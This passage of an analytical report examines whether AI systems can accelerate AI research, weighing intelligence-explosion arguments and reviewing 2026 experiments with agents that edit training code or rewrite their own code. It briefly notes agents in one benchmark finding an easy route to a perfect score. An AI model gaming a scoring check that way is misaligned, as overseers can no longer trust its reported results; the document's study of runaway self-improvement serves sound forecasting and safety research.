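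The extrapolation starts from tiny models and spans several powers of ten, so a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the multipliers considerably. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers. The tuning studies of 2017 to 2019 showed that neglected designs often improve when properly tuned, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI suspects that better data may account for most software progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put its contribution at a factor of 3 or less and leave it out of their total as too uncertain.

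Collaborators cut the record time for training GPT-2 from 45 minutes to 3 within a year, which seems to conflict with such small gains from small changes. Part of the speedup came from using lower-precision arithmetic and keeping the chips busier, which save time without reducing the number of operations. The collaborators were also optimising for a single small target.

### What people had to put in

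Progress stayed steady while its inputs grew enormously. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which is more than a million-fold in ten years. Staff numbers also rose, and Cunningham and colleagues take staff and experiment compute together to have roughly tripled each year.

Many fields show the same pattern, and Thorstad adds farming to the examples of drugs and chips. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, after inflation, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch, even for a better angler. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) counts 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s, when researchers also improved 34% of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because the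 easy ideas had been found, or because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows.

But ideas can get harder to find and still leave room for a runaway loop. Chips are the clearest case. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteen-fold over the same period, which is about four doublings of effort. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistor counts, which puts the returns to research, r, at about 5, above the threshold of 1 for a runaway loop. Chip progress did not run away because the chips were not doing the research. Falling research productivity shows that the exponent b in the growth model is above zero, but whether a loop can run away depends on the ratio of a to b.

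The same arithmetic bears on Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom, who had read the record of computing as a reason to expect an explosion. In Bostrom's model, the rate of change of intelligence I is the design effort divided by the difficulty of adding one more unit. If intelligence doubled regularly while effort stayed constant, then the difficulty must have fallen in proportion to 1/I. Once the machine itself supplies the effort, effort is proportional to I, and

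dI/dt = c × I²

This grows without limit in a finite time. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant and that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware. The first correction alone changes little, because it gives an exponent of 2 − 1/r, which is 1.8 for chips, and any exponent above 1 still produces growth without limit in a finite time.

Thorstad's second correction matters much more. Transistors per chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance. If better hardware or software adds so little ability, the loop is weak at that step, however large r is.

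How weak the gains look depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Neither rating nor odds is the true measure of intelligence. For an AI research loop, the relevant measure is how much more research the better system gets done, and we can't get that figure from games or weather forecasts.

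### From the record to the conclusion

The four best-known sceptics each put their weight on a different premise.

Chollet's argument needs the premise that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If that is true, better artificial brains will not change the pace of research. He argues that science advances only linearly even though its tools keep improving, since physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and mathematics moves no faster than it did in 1920. He adds that robots help build better robots, empires use their power to gain more power, and money makes money, all without an explosion.

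That last example is a poor fit, because money at a constant rate of return grows exponentially. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about world output, which is also far from linear. His main objection is to the premise about brains. He would expect progress to speed up perhaps 50-fold if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers, and at most 5-fold if only the computers were a thousand times faster. These are guesses, and the first is bold. In the table of thinking against compute, a thousand times more thinking gave a 32-fold speedup when the two substitute for each other fairly well, and only a tenfold speedup when they do so slightly less well. But even a tenfold speedup would mean that brains had been a bottleneck.

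On this view, the individual researcher's mind stayed fixed from 2012 to 2024. Networks, chips and software got better, but every new researcher started from nothing and took decades to train, and nobody could copy a good one. The number of researchers grew, so the human contribution was not constant, but Yudkowsky thinks adding people is a poor substitute for better minds. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who planned their moves together online. One game proves little about laboratories, which divide work in ways that chess does not permit.

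Hanson's premise is about the size of the steps, which he and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and on stage in 2011, according to the page on their debate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that innovation is mostly many little things, with an occasional bigger one, and that citations show no field in which progress comes in large lumps. He therefore doubts that human-level AI will arrive without much warning. This counts against one project leaping ahead on a single insight, but a loop of many small gains could still accelerate.

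The work on the origins of algorithmic progress complicates Hanson's picture, because a single design change accounts for nearly three-quarters of the measured gain. But most of that gain came gradually, as budgets grew each year, so anyone looking only at the trend could not have distinguished one large idea from a long series of ordinary improvements.

In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, Lambert responds to *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI speeds up AI research twofold and eventually a hundredfold or more. He argues that such multipliers would require research to be limited entirely by the efficiency of code and the effort of implementing ideas. In practice, he finds research far messier, with researchers exploring data, building up intuitions and taking risks on large training runs. While building a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of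 examples about following instructions also made it better at mathematics. He considers this a lucky find that an optimiser could not have reached through incremental improvements.

Lambert gives other reasons why progress has not run away. Laboratories buy training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks, so a steep rise in scores partly reflects their choice of data. Each further step in scale costs more, and he thinks progress has followed compute too closely to be self-reinforcing. He expects AI to make research easier and faster but sees no obvious acceleration coming.

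His point about compute fits the finding that large budgets produced much of the measured efficiency gain. His point about messy research, however, describes what models could and could not do in 2025, so it only shows a limit on how much AI could contribute to research at that time. Better models could make it out of date even if ideas stayed just as hard to find.

Thorstad relies least on the record and puts the burden of proof on the believers. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what gets designed, with Alan Turing as his example. Thorstad answers that this example is a single point on a curve, chosen from a time before the easy ideas had run out. His criticism applies equally well to sceptics who rely on the record from 2012 to 2024, because those years are also one stretch of a curve, during which AI did little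 of the research.

Thorstad illustrates the danger of extrapolation with world population. It grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad uses the example to argue against people who project acceleration, but it is equally an argument against projecting any trend past a change in the forces behind it.

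### What the early stages of a loop would look like

The researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason for not expecting an explosion in the record. He thinks weaker systems will transform the world before the strongest ones exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period, growing about 19% a year on average, before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. At recent rates, output takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

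Applied to AI research, his view implies that a real loop would at first look like ordinary progress, only somewhat faster. In the growth model, too, progress speeds up only modestly until AI's weight nears the threshold.

If Christiano is right, the sceptics can count every year without acceleration as evidence that a runaway loop is still some way off. Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt change, so on his view a decade of steady progress is less reassuring. On either view, such a decade is not evidence that a loop will never form.

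### Testing the inference

In *New report*, which announced his 2013 report on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumptions about returns and say which of them past observations had already ruled out. Bayes' rule is a simple way to do this. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the first.

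The first of three hypotheses is that no runaway loop is possible. The second is that one is possible, but only once AI does most of the research. Eth and Davidson hold a view of this kind, in which a runaway loop may follow once AI can automate AI research and a laboratory can run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The third is that even small automated gains compound, so something like architecture search should have set off a loop years ago. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

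| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of a steady record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runaway is possible | 40% | 95% | 50% |
| Runaway needs AI to do most of the research | 40% | 90% | 47% |
| Small automated gains already compound | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The third hypothesis becomes very unlikely. The other two remain almost equally likely, because both made the observed record probable. A sceptic might say that 90% is too high, since AI could have taken over most research earlier. Using 70% instead gives final figures of 56%, 41% and 3%, which is still a small shift for more than a decade of evidence.

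The second hypothesis is as old as the subject. Good's 1965 argument begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at designing machines. Some believers may have adopted the hypothesis only after nothing had happened, but a sceptic has a stronger case against the excitement over AutoML in the 2010s. Anyone who expected those programs' improvements to compound made a prediction that failed, and the record counts heavily against that view.

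Better measurement of the same years would not have helped much. In the growth model, an AI weight of 5% gives a 1% speedup. That would shorten the 8-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues by two and a half days, and the interval around their estimate is nine months wide.

The evidence becomes useful as AI's weight grows. At a weight of 50%, steady growth in the model is more than twice as fast with an r of 1.2 as with an r of 0.8. A difference that large would show even in rough data, if the growth in chips could be separated out. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 therefore matter more than those from the decade before.

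### What follows about the size of returns

The record does put an upper limit on r. The strength of the loop, k, is r multiplied by AI's weight in research, and progress that did not keep accelerating suggests that k stayed below 1. That would put r below 100 if the weight was 1%, below 20 if it was 5%, and below 4 if it was 25%. The limit would fall to 1 only if AI did all the research. These limits are approximate, because a loop with k just above 1 accelerates slowly and could have gone unnoticed.

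Chollet's broad version of the loop gives a tighter limit than the version about tuning. If we count compilers, software libraries and search engines as machines that help to improve machines, together they surely contributed more to research than AutoML alone. But the limit then applies to all these tools combined, and they never came close to replacing researchers.

A second approach takes the measurements from these years and divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, a shortcut from Cunningham and colleagues. The table uses their figure for research effort, which triples each year.

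| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small constant budget | 1.35 times | 0.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | 2.1 times | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 0.9 |
| MIRI, catch-up, median | 16 times | 2.5 |

The rows cover different periods and count different things, and the tripling of research effort is a rough estimate for recent years. If it only doubled each year, every value of r would be about 60% higher, and the middle two would both be above 1.

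None of the rows measures quite the right thing either, because a runaway loop in software alone would have to find its gains on a large budget that does not grow. The budget in the first row is constant but too small to benefit much from the transformer. In the next two rows budgets grew, and that growth may have produced some of the gains that appear to come from research. From 2012 to 2024 the leading laboratories never held a large budget constant for long, so the record does not directly show the returns to research on such a budget.

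## Do AI agents that edit training code do more than tune it?

Automated tuning levels off because a program can only choose from the options that people gave it. A language model that edits the training code has no such list, so it can rewrite the loss, add a layer or replace the optimiser as well as change numbers. In 2026 several groups tested how much of this freedom such agents use.

### How autoresearch works

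The best-known example is *autoresearch*, a small project that Karpathy released in March 2026. It divides the work among three files. The first prepares the data and scores the results, and nobody edits it during a run. The second contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may edit any part of it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

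The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training file.
2. The file trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one chip.
3. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts held-out text.
4. If the score is better than the best so far, the edit stays and becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent restores the old version.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is in **bits per byte**, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The fixed time limit lets the agent compare very different changes. A bigger network may learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in five minutes. But the search finds the best model for five minutes of training on one type of chip, which may not be the best for a longer run.

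Keeping changes that score better is one of the oldest search methods. The new part is that the changes are proposed by a language model trained on a great deal of text about how to train neural networks.

In the main run, Karpathy left a private version working for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), their benefits added up instead of overlapping.

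Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. According to his own notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100 chips fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. He credits the agent with all of the improvements. Across five runs, the new version's average score on 22 tests was higher than the best score from seven runs of the old version. The agent had not used the larger model in its search, so the gains were not limited to the small one. The new version trained on about 8% less text, which accounts for most of the time saved.

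The earlier records on the same leaderboard, which nanochat lists, put the 11% in proportion.

| Main change | Found by | Hours to match GPT-2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with fewer digits | Karpathy | 3.04 to 2.91 | 4% |
| Twice as much text per training step | Karpathy | 2.91 to 2.76 | 5% |
| A different collection of training text | Another user, with Karpathy | 2.76 to 2.02 | 27% |
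| About 20 changes to the training code | The agent | 2.02 to 1.80 | 11% |

In two days, the agent achieved a larger gain than either of Karpathy's own changes. But the largest gain came from new training text, which the public version of autoresearch could not have found because its agent is not allowed to edit the file that prepares the data. Karpathy had tried several other text collections, always with worse results, before another user found one that worked.

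### What the agent changed

The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes two changes from the main run that were repairs. The code for attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on, lacked a multiplier that controls how sharply it focuses. One group of weights also had no **regularisation**, a penalty that stops weights from growing too large. An ordinary tuner would have missed both because neither had a setting for it to adjust. An experienced engineer who noticed the gaps would have known how to fix them.

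A smaller run, in which the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, is documented in more detail. Garry's List reproduces the labels of eleven of those changes. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* helps sort them, because Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract every named setting from the training file and found 14.

| Kind of change | Number | Examples |
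|---|---|---|
| New value for one of the 14 named settings | 7 | Smaller batches, two higher learning rates, nine layers instead of eight |
| New value for something else in the code | 4 | How far back most layers look, a constant used to encode word order |
| New design | 0 | |

Six of the seven changes in the top row fall within the ranges that Ferreira and colleagues gave to ordinary tuning programs. The seventh, a pattern of short-range and long-range attention layers, was not among the options they listed. The tuning programs could not have made the four changes in the middle row either. A person could have added all five to the search space, so this agent enlarged the space only by finding more values to tune.

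Critics complained that autoresearch had reinvented hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy called this wrong and short-sighted because the agent learns from its experiments as it goes and can change the code in any way. But he conceded that without more specific instructions, the agent seemed to fall back on something like tuning.

The agent keeps every edit that improves its score, but with hundreds of trials and a little noise in each score, some useless edits will look like improvements. One of the eleven changes was a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first 5% of training. Its benefit did not reproduce in another session, and changing the random seed, which affects only luck, did not help there either. The test on the 24-layer model is therefore better evidence than the agent's own log.

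### Agents against ordinary tuners

Ferreira and colleagues then compared nine search methods on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours on one chip, in five-minute trials, and they ran each one three times with different random starts. All began from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

Two of the ordinary tuners, TPE and CMA-ES, did especially well. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES samples settings from a probability distribution centred on promising values, then moves and reshapes the distribution according to the results.

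| Method | What it could change | Best score, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Code-editing agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | The whole training file | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Code-editing agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | The whole training file | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
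| CMA-ES with help from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The best code-editing agent and TPE are effectively tied. Their scores differ by 0.0002, while each method's scores varied by ten times as much between random starts. Ferreira and colleagues say that the agent "still falls short" of TPE, but three runs are too few to show that.

The tie is a disappointing result for the agent, which could rewrite everything but did no better than a program adjusting 14 numbers. The comparison also favored the agent slightly, because the 24 hours did not include the time the language models spent generating output. But TPE depended on choices people had made. Karpathy had chosen which numbers to name at the top of the file, and Ferreira and colleagues had set a sensible range for each. The agent needed neither the list nor the ranges, and it had no tools for looking up papers or documentation.

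Language models did worst when they had to choose from the same 14 settings as the tuners. One reason was that they kept poor track of which combinations had failed. A trial fails if the network is too big for the chip's memory. This happened in 56% of random trials but only 11% of trials run by the tuner TPE, because TPE learned which combinations to avoid. Two methods built around a mid-sized language model failed in 48% and 61% of trials, even though the model could see every earlier failure.

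This suggests dividing the labour, as the hybrid in the bottom row does. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials a language model is given CMA-ES's current state and may replace its proposal. In one such trial, the model changed the proposed batch size from 61 examples to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a kind of attention that uses less memory. The hybrid had the best result of the study with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, but it did worse than CMA-ES alone when a smaller model handled 80% of trials.

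*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) made a second comparison at equal budgets, using tables of data instead of text. The language model's apparent advantage in finding good settings quickly came mostly from the sensible defaults it started with. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points to the score used for tuning and gave no measurable improvement on held-out data. An ordinary tuner that started from the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then did better.

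Both studies tested agents on tuning tasks that tuners already do well, so they provide little evidence about problems where the best move is to change the training method itself.

### Do agents change how a model learns?

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that edit training code do more than tune it. It counts a change to a hyperparameter as tuning, and a change that rewrites part of the training algorithm, such as the loss or the rule that updates the weights, as algorithmic. The length of an edit doesn't determine which kind it is, so even a one-line edit can be a new algorithm.

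The test uses ten research projects, each with its own way of training or modifying a model. An agent has four hours on one chip to improve the code, and can check its ideas against a preliminary score that takes little compute. The test keeps only the code and runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and then a hidden program scores the result. The project's original code is run and scored the same way.

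To compare ten different measures, Chi and colleagues convert each to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing gets 0, the project's own algorithm gets 0.1 and a perfect result gets 1. Above 0.1 the formula is:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original result to a perfect one)

In one project, for example, the task is **pruning**, which means deleting some of a model's weights while damaging it as little as possible. The original code leaves a model with a perplexity of 53.4. One agent got this down to 16.2, which lowered the loss from 3.98 to 2.79. A perfect loss is 0, so the agent closed 30% of the gap and scored 0.37.

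Chi and colleagues tested six AI systems at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and in 124 attempts the agent made the project worse. The scores understate the agents' performance because some of the scales have a maximum that nobody can reach. For example, a perfect perplexity score would require predicting every word of real text with certainty.

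A separate language model sorted 263 of the agents' submissions. In 141, the agent had changed only the run's settings, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to use. In the other 122, the agent had changed how the model learns. Agents rewrote the loss in 87 submissions and added a new source of feedback in 66.

The 122 submissions that changed the learning scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Part of the gap comes from one project in which agents found an easy way to a perfect score, but without that project the averages are still 0.182 and 0.128. Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems changed the learning more often, so the gap may partly reflect the strength of the systems. They also define learning broadly, including changes to the training data.

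More reasoning led agents to change how the model learns much more often. They did so in 8% of submissions at the lowest effort setting and 64% at the highest. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Some of these changes were far more than tuning. In the project with the easy perfect score, the original code trains a model by trial and error to solve puzzles on a board. Several agents instead had a program work out the best moves and trained the model to copy them. In the pruning project, one agent added two rounds of training in which the pruned model learns to imitate the original model, and lowered the perplexity to about 13.

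The third example that Chi and colleagues describe in detail had a more modest outcome. The task was to combine 72 trained models into one by averaging their weights. The agent first rebuilt the testing code so that scoring a combination took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. It then compared five methods, including one that learned how much each model should count. The learned method scored 70.20%, slightly below the 70.25% from a well-known method that adds models one at a time, so the faster testing code was the more valuable product.

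Agents can do more than tune, and by the summer of 2026 the strongest often did when given enough time to think. But copying an expert's moves and imitating a larger model are long-established techniques. The agents recognised where a known idea would help, which is a large part of many researchers' work. They didn't show that they could come up with an idea nobody had tried.

### When known ideas are not allowed

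The company Prime Intellect tested that more directly, using the public contest in which people had cut the time to train a small GPT-2. One branch of the contest fixes the network and the data and measures training in steps instead of minutes. Entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.7. They did about 10,000 training runs in 14,000 chip-hours. The best result was 2,930 training steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

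That 2% lead depends heavily on other people's work. The agents could read the contest's public entries, and the winning combination used several optimiser changes that human contributors had just published. When the human record overtook the agents, the agents adopted the new ideas and regained the lead.

In one of the four rounds, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is the clearest evidence in the record that agents lacked original ideas, but it isn't strong, because people did not attempt the same round and most of their original ideas would presumably have failed too. Prime Intellect calls the experiments rough and regards them as a lower bound on what agents can do.

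The agents also made mistakes of judgment that had little to do with originality. They sometimes rejected a new optimiser after testing it without retuning the learning rate. Human researchers had made the same unfair comparison before the tuning studies of 2017 to 2019 exposed it. The agents kept adding components and seldom checked whether the old ones were still useful. When the staff had Claude remove components and retune what was left, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record. One agent could spend hours on the same few settings, while the other kept stopping to ask for directions despite orders to work without them. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

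The results are similar in the main branch of the contest, which measures time in minutes. By March 2026 it had 77 records, four of which credited an AI agent alongside a person. Those agents rewrote low-level code, adjusted schedules and improved how the chips share work. One found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

### Speeding up the training of leading models

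All these models are tiny. The best-documented case at full scale is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

One of the programs it improved was a **kernel** (a piece of low-level code) that multiplies matrices while Gemini trains. The new kernel was 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the old kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by no more than about 5%.

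Unlike autoresearch, AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it runs on, so later versions of it can benefit. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that raising a model by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more efficiency. At that rate, a 1% saving adds less than a tenth of a point, and Google can make that saving only once. This feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself.

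Anthropic reports a much larger number. It gives its models the same task each time, speeding up the code that trains a small language model. The speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. Models got much better at this kind of engineering within a year.

Code that can be made 52 times faster was inefficient to begin with, so the 52 doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic can now train its own models. Each new model also starts from the same code, so the speed-ups don't build on one another. A fixed task can show that models have improved at it, but not whether the improvements they find make the next one easier to find. Anthropic also chose the problem and how to score it in advance, so the task doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

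The results look more consistent when the starting code is taken into account.

| What the agents started from | What they gained |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's fixed training task | 98% less time |
| nanochat, which Karpathy had tuned by hand | 11% less time |
| A contest that many people had entered | 2% fewer steps |
| The code that trains Gemini | 1% less time |

The rows use different models, budgets and measures, so the exact figures are not comparable. Still, their order is what we would expect if agents mostly make improvements that people have not yet got round to making. A laboratory's best-maintained code has few of these left, although its newer and messier code may have many.

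### A test of open-ended research

The agents discussed so far all had a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave the agents two research questions from papers that were not yet public, so the models could not have seen the answers during training. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results.

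The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, including writing the code and getting the experiments to run. The original authors still rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. The agents could not turn working experiments into research that experts on the question would accept.

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents succeeded half the time, they would still fail twice in a row in a quarter of such tests. Statistically, two failures rule out only a success rate above about 78%. The judges also had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them stricter. Even so, the result is consistent with Prime Intellect's round of novel ideas. In both, the agents ran experiments competently but had trouble when there was no existing score or published method to guide them.

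### How much of research is engineering?

Whether this weakness matters depends on what frontier research consists of. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that much of it is engineering of this kind. If he is right, agents can speed up AI development without brilliant ideas, by doing the ordinary work faster and in larger amounts. The opposing view is that progress depends on choosing the right questions, and that engineering is only the means of pursuing them.

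The GPT-2 contest supports Ball's view. Its records cut training time 31-fold in under two years. Ideas that needed little or moderate originality, such as adopting a newly released software library, account for about 21-fold of that, although sorting ideas by originality involves judgment. The nanochat leaderboard is similar, since none of its records required a new theory.

The longer history is less favourable to Ball. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they measured to the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and no amount of careful engineering on LSTMs would have produced the transformer. Such inventions are probably rare, and laboratories probably spend most of their time on other work, as Ball could reply. But a rare invention can still determine how much that other work can achieve.

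Thorstad's point that the slowest part of a process limits the whole applies here too. If engineering fills 80% of a researcher's time and agents reduce that time to zero, the researcher can finish at most five times as much work. If it fills 95%, the limit is twenty times. A forecast based on Ball's claim therefore needs a precise figure, because the limit is four times higher if "nearly all" means 95% than if "most" means 80%.

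The two views are easier to reconcile when we consider how much time and compute an experiment takes. In Karpathy's run, about 680 of the 700 experiments led to nothing. This hardly mattered because each took only five minutes, so an agent could make up for mediocre judgment by trying many ideas. A laboratory can run only a few experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so good judgment in choosing them matters a great deal.

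Ball's view is therefore strongest where small experiments predict what will happen in large models. The autoresearch changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, but both models are very small, and the new optimisers Ma tested lost most of their advantage across a similar range of sizes.

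## Do systems that rewrite their own code get better at rewriting it?

An agent in autoresearch edits a training file, and the agent itself is unchanged after 700 experiments. Since 2023, several groups have built agents that edit their own code instead. These agents' scores usually rise, but a higher score does not show that a system has become better at rewriting itself. Testing that requires the comparison described earlier, in which the original and improved systems work on the same new improvement task with the same starting code and budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls this a **swap test**.

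### Why a rising score is not enough

A fair comparison of two versions of a system requires both to start from the same code, because some programs are easier to improve than others. Suppose programs A and B both score zero, but any improver can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early version of the system works on A and a later version works on B, the later one looks eight times as good even though they are equally skilled. A system that rewrites itself changes both its code and its skill in every round, so the record of a single run is not enough to separate their effects.

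Luck is another problem. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. Scores are noisy, so the second program tested has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Many researchers only repeat the whole run with the improver frozen. This weaker control shows whether letting the improver change helps, but because the two runs soon work on different code, it doesn't show whether the later improver is better than the earlier one at the same job.

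Swap tests are rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* found 26 studies claiming a better improver among papers posted up to mid-October 2026. Of these, 23 reported some kind of comparison, but only 4 started both improvers from identical code with matched budgets.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is an early example built on language models. It starts with a seed improver, a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code. The seed improver then works on its own code, and the result becomes the next improver:

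I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the score that the improver tries to raise. An improver's score is how much it improves a set of other programs. This comes close to a swap test, but it does not directly measure skill at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues chose it on the intuition that a program good at improving other programs would probably be good at improving improvers too.

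In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, a program that rewrote its own code got better at improving code when it used GPT-4, but not when it used the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The process never changed the language model itself, so every idea for improving the program had to be one the model could already generate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats these steps:

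1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A reasoning model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent takes a short coding test, and a longer one if it does well.
5. If the new agent works, it joins the archive.

The weights of the language models stayed frozen throughout. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed too.

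The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The first agent solved 20% of them, and the best later agent solved 50%. In one of two controls, the original agent made every edit, so the improver never changed. In the other, the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working agent.

The original paper attributed the full system's lead over the fixed editor to compounding self-improvement, in which better agents make better edits. Rong He tested this explanation on the public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). One test was a simulation in which edits are as likely to do harm as good, and the archive keeps those that happen to help.

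| Run | Best score | Simulated best score, median | Simulated range, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among random edits is enough to reproduce all three results. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so this does not rule out other explanations. But the ranges for the first two runs overlap so much that an 11-point gap between single runs could easily be chance.

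The individual edits support the same conclusion. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Better parents did not make better edits: for each extra point in a parent's score, its edits gained 0.15 points less, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero. The edits also weren't aimed at particular failures. Of 145 changes He could check, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, and about 16 would have done so by chance. For instance, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

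He did find that more attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves than when the original agent edited its descendants. The agents may have become better at rewriting code, or its own code may be easier for an agent to edit than another agent's. A swap test, which gives both editors the same code, could have helped distinguish these explanations.

A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes into account that an agent that performs well may not produce descendants that do. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system guides its search by a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, which depends on how well an agent's descendants perform. This helps the search find productive lines of agents, but people still wrote the selection rule.

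### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing itself. This link is missing for an agent that gets better at grading mathematics, because grading is not a coding task.

*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting two agents into a single editable program. The task agent does the job, and the **meta agent** rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The system can therefore change how it makes later changes. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reuses the four test areas from *Hyperagents* and lists them as coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading Olympiad mathematics.

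An improver that can be edited need not become better at improving. To tell whether it has, we need to compare what different versions of the meta agent produce from the same starting point. *SelfSearch* (2026) provides some evidence from a related system, in which each new agent reads records of earlier self-modifications and then makes the next one. When researchers removed parts of the method, a comparison with a frozen improver suggested that letting the improver change contributed to success. This comparison does not show how much more skilled the later versions were.

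*Organon* (2026) reports seven runs in which the agent made no progress until it had modified itself. But the early failures had specific causes. In one run, the parts of the system that wrote solutions had no instructions about what form the output should take. Fixing a fault like this can turn failure into success once, but the same repair can't produce another gain in the next round.

### AIDE²: eight days without supervision

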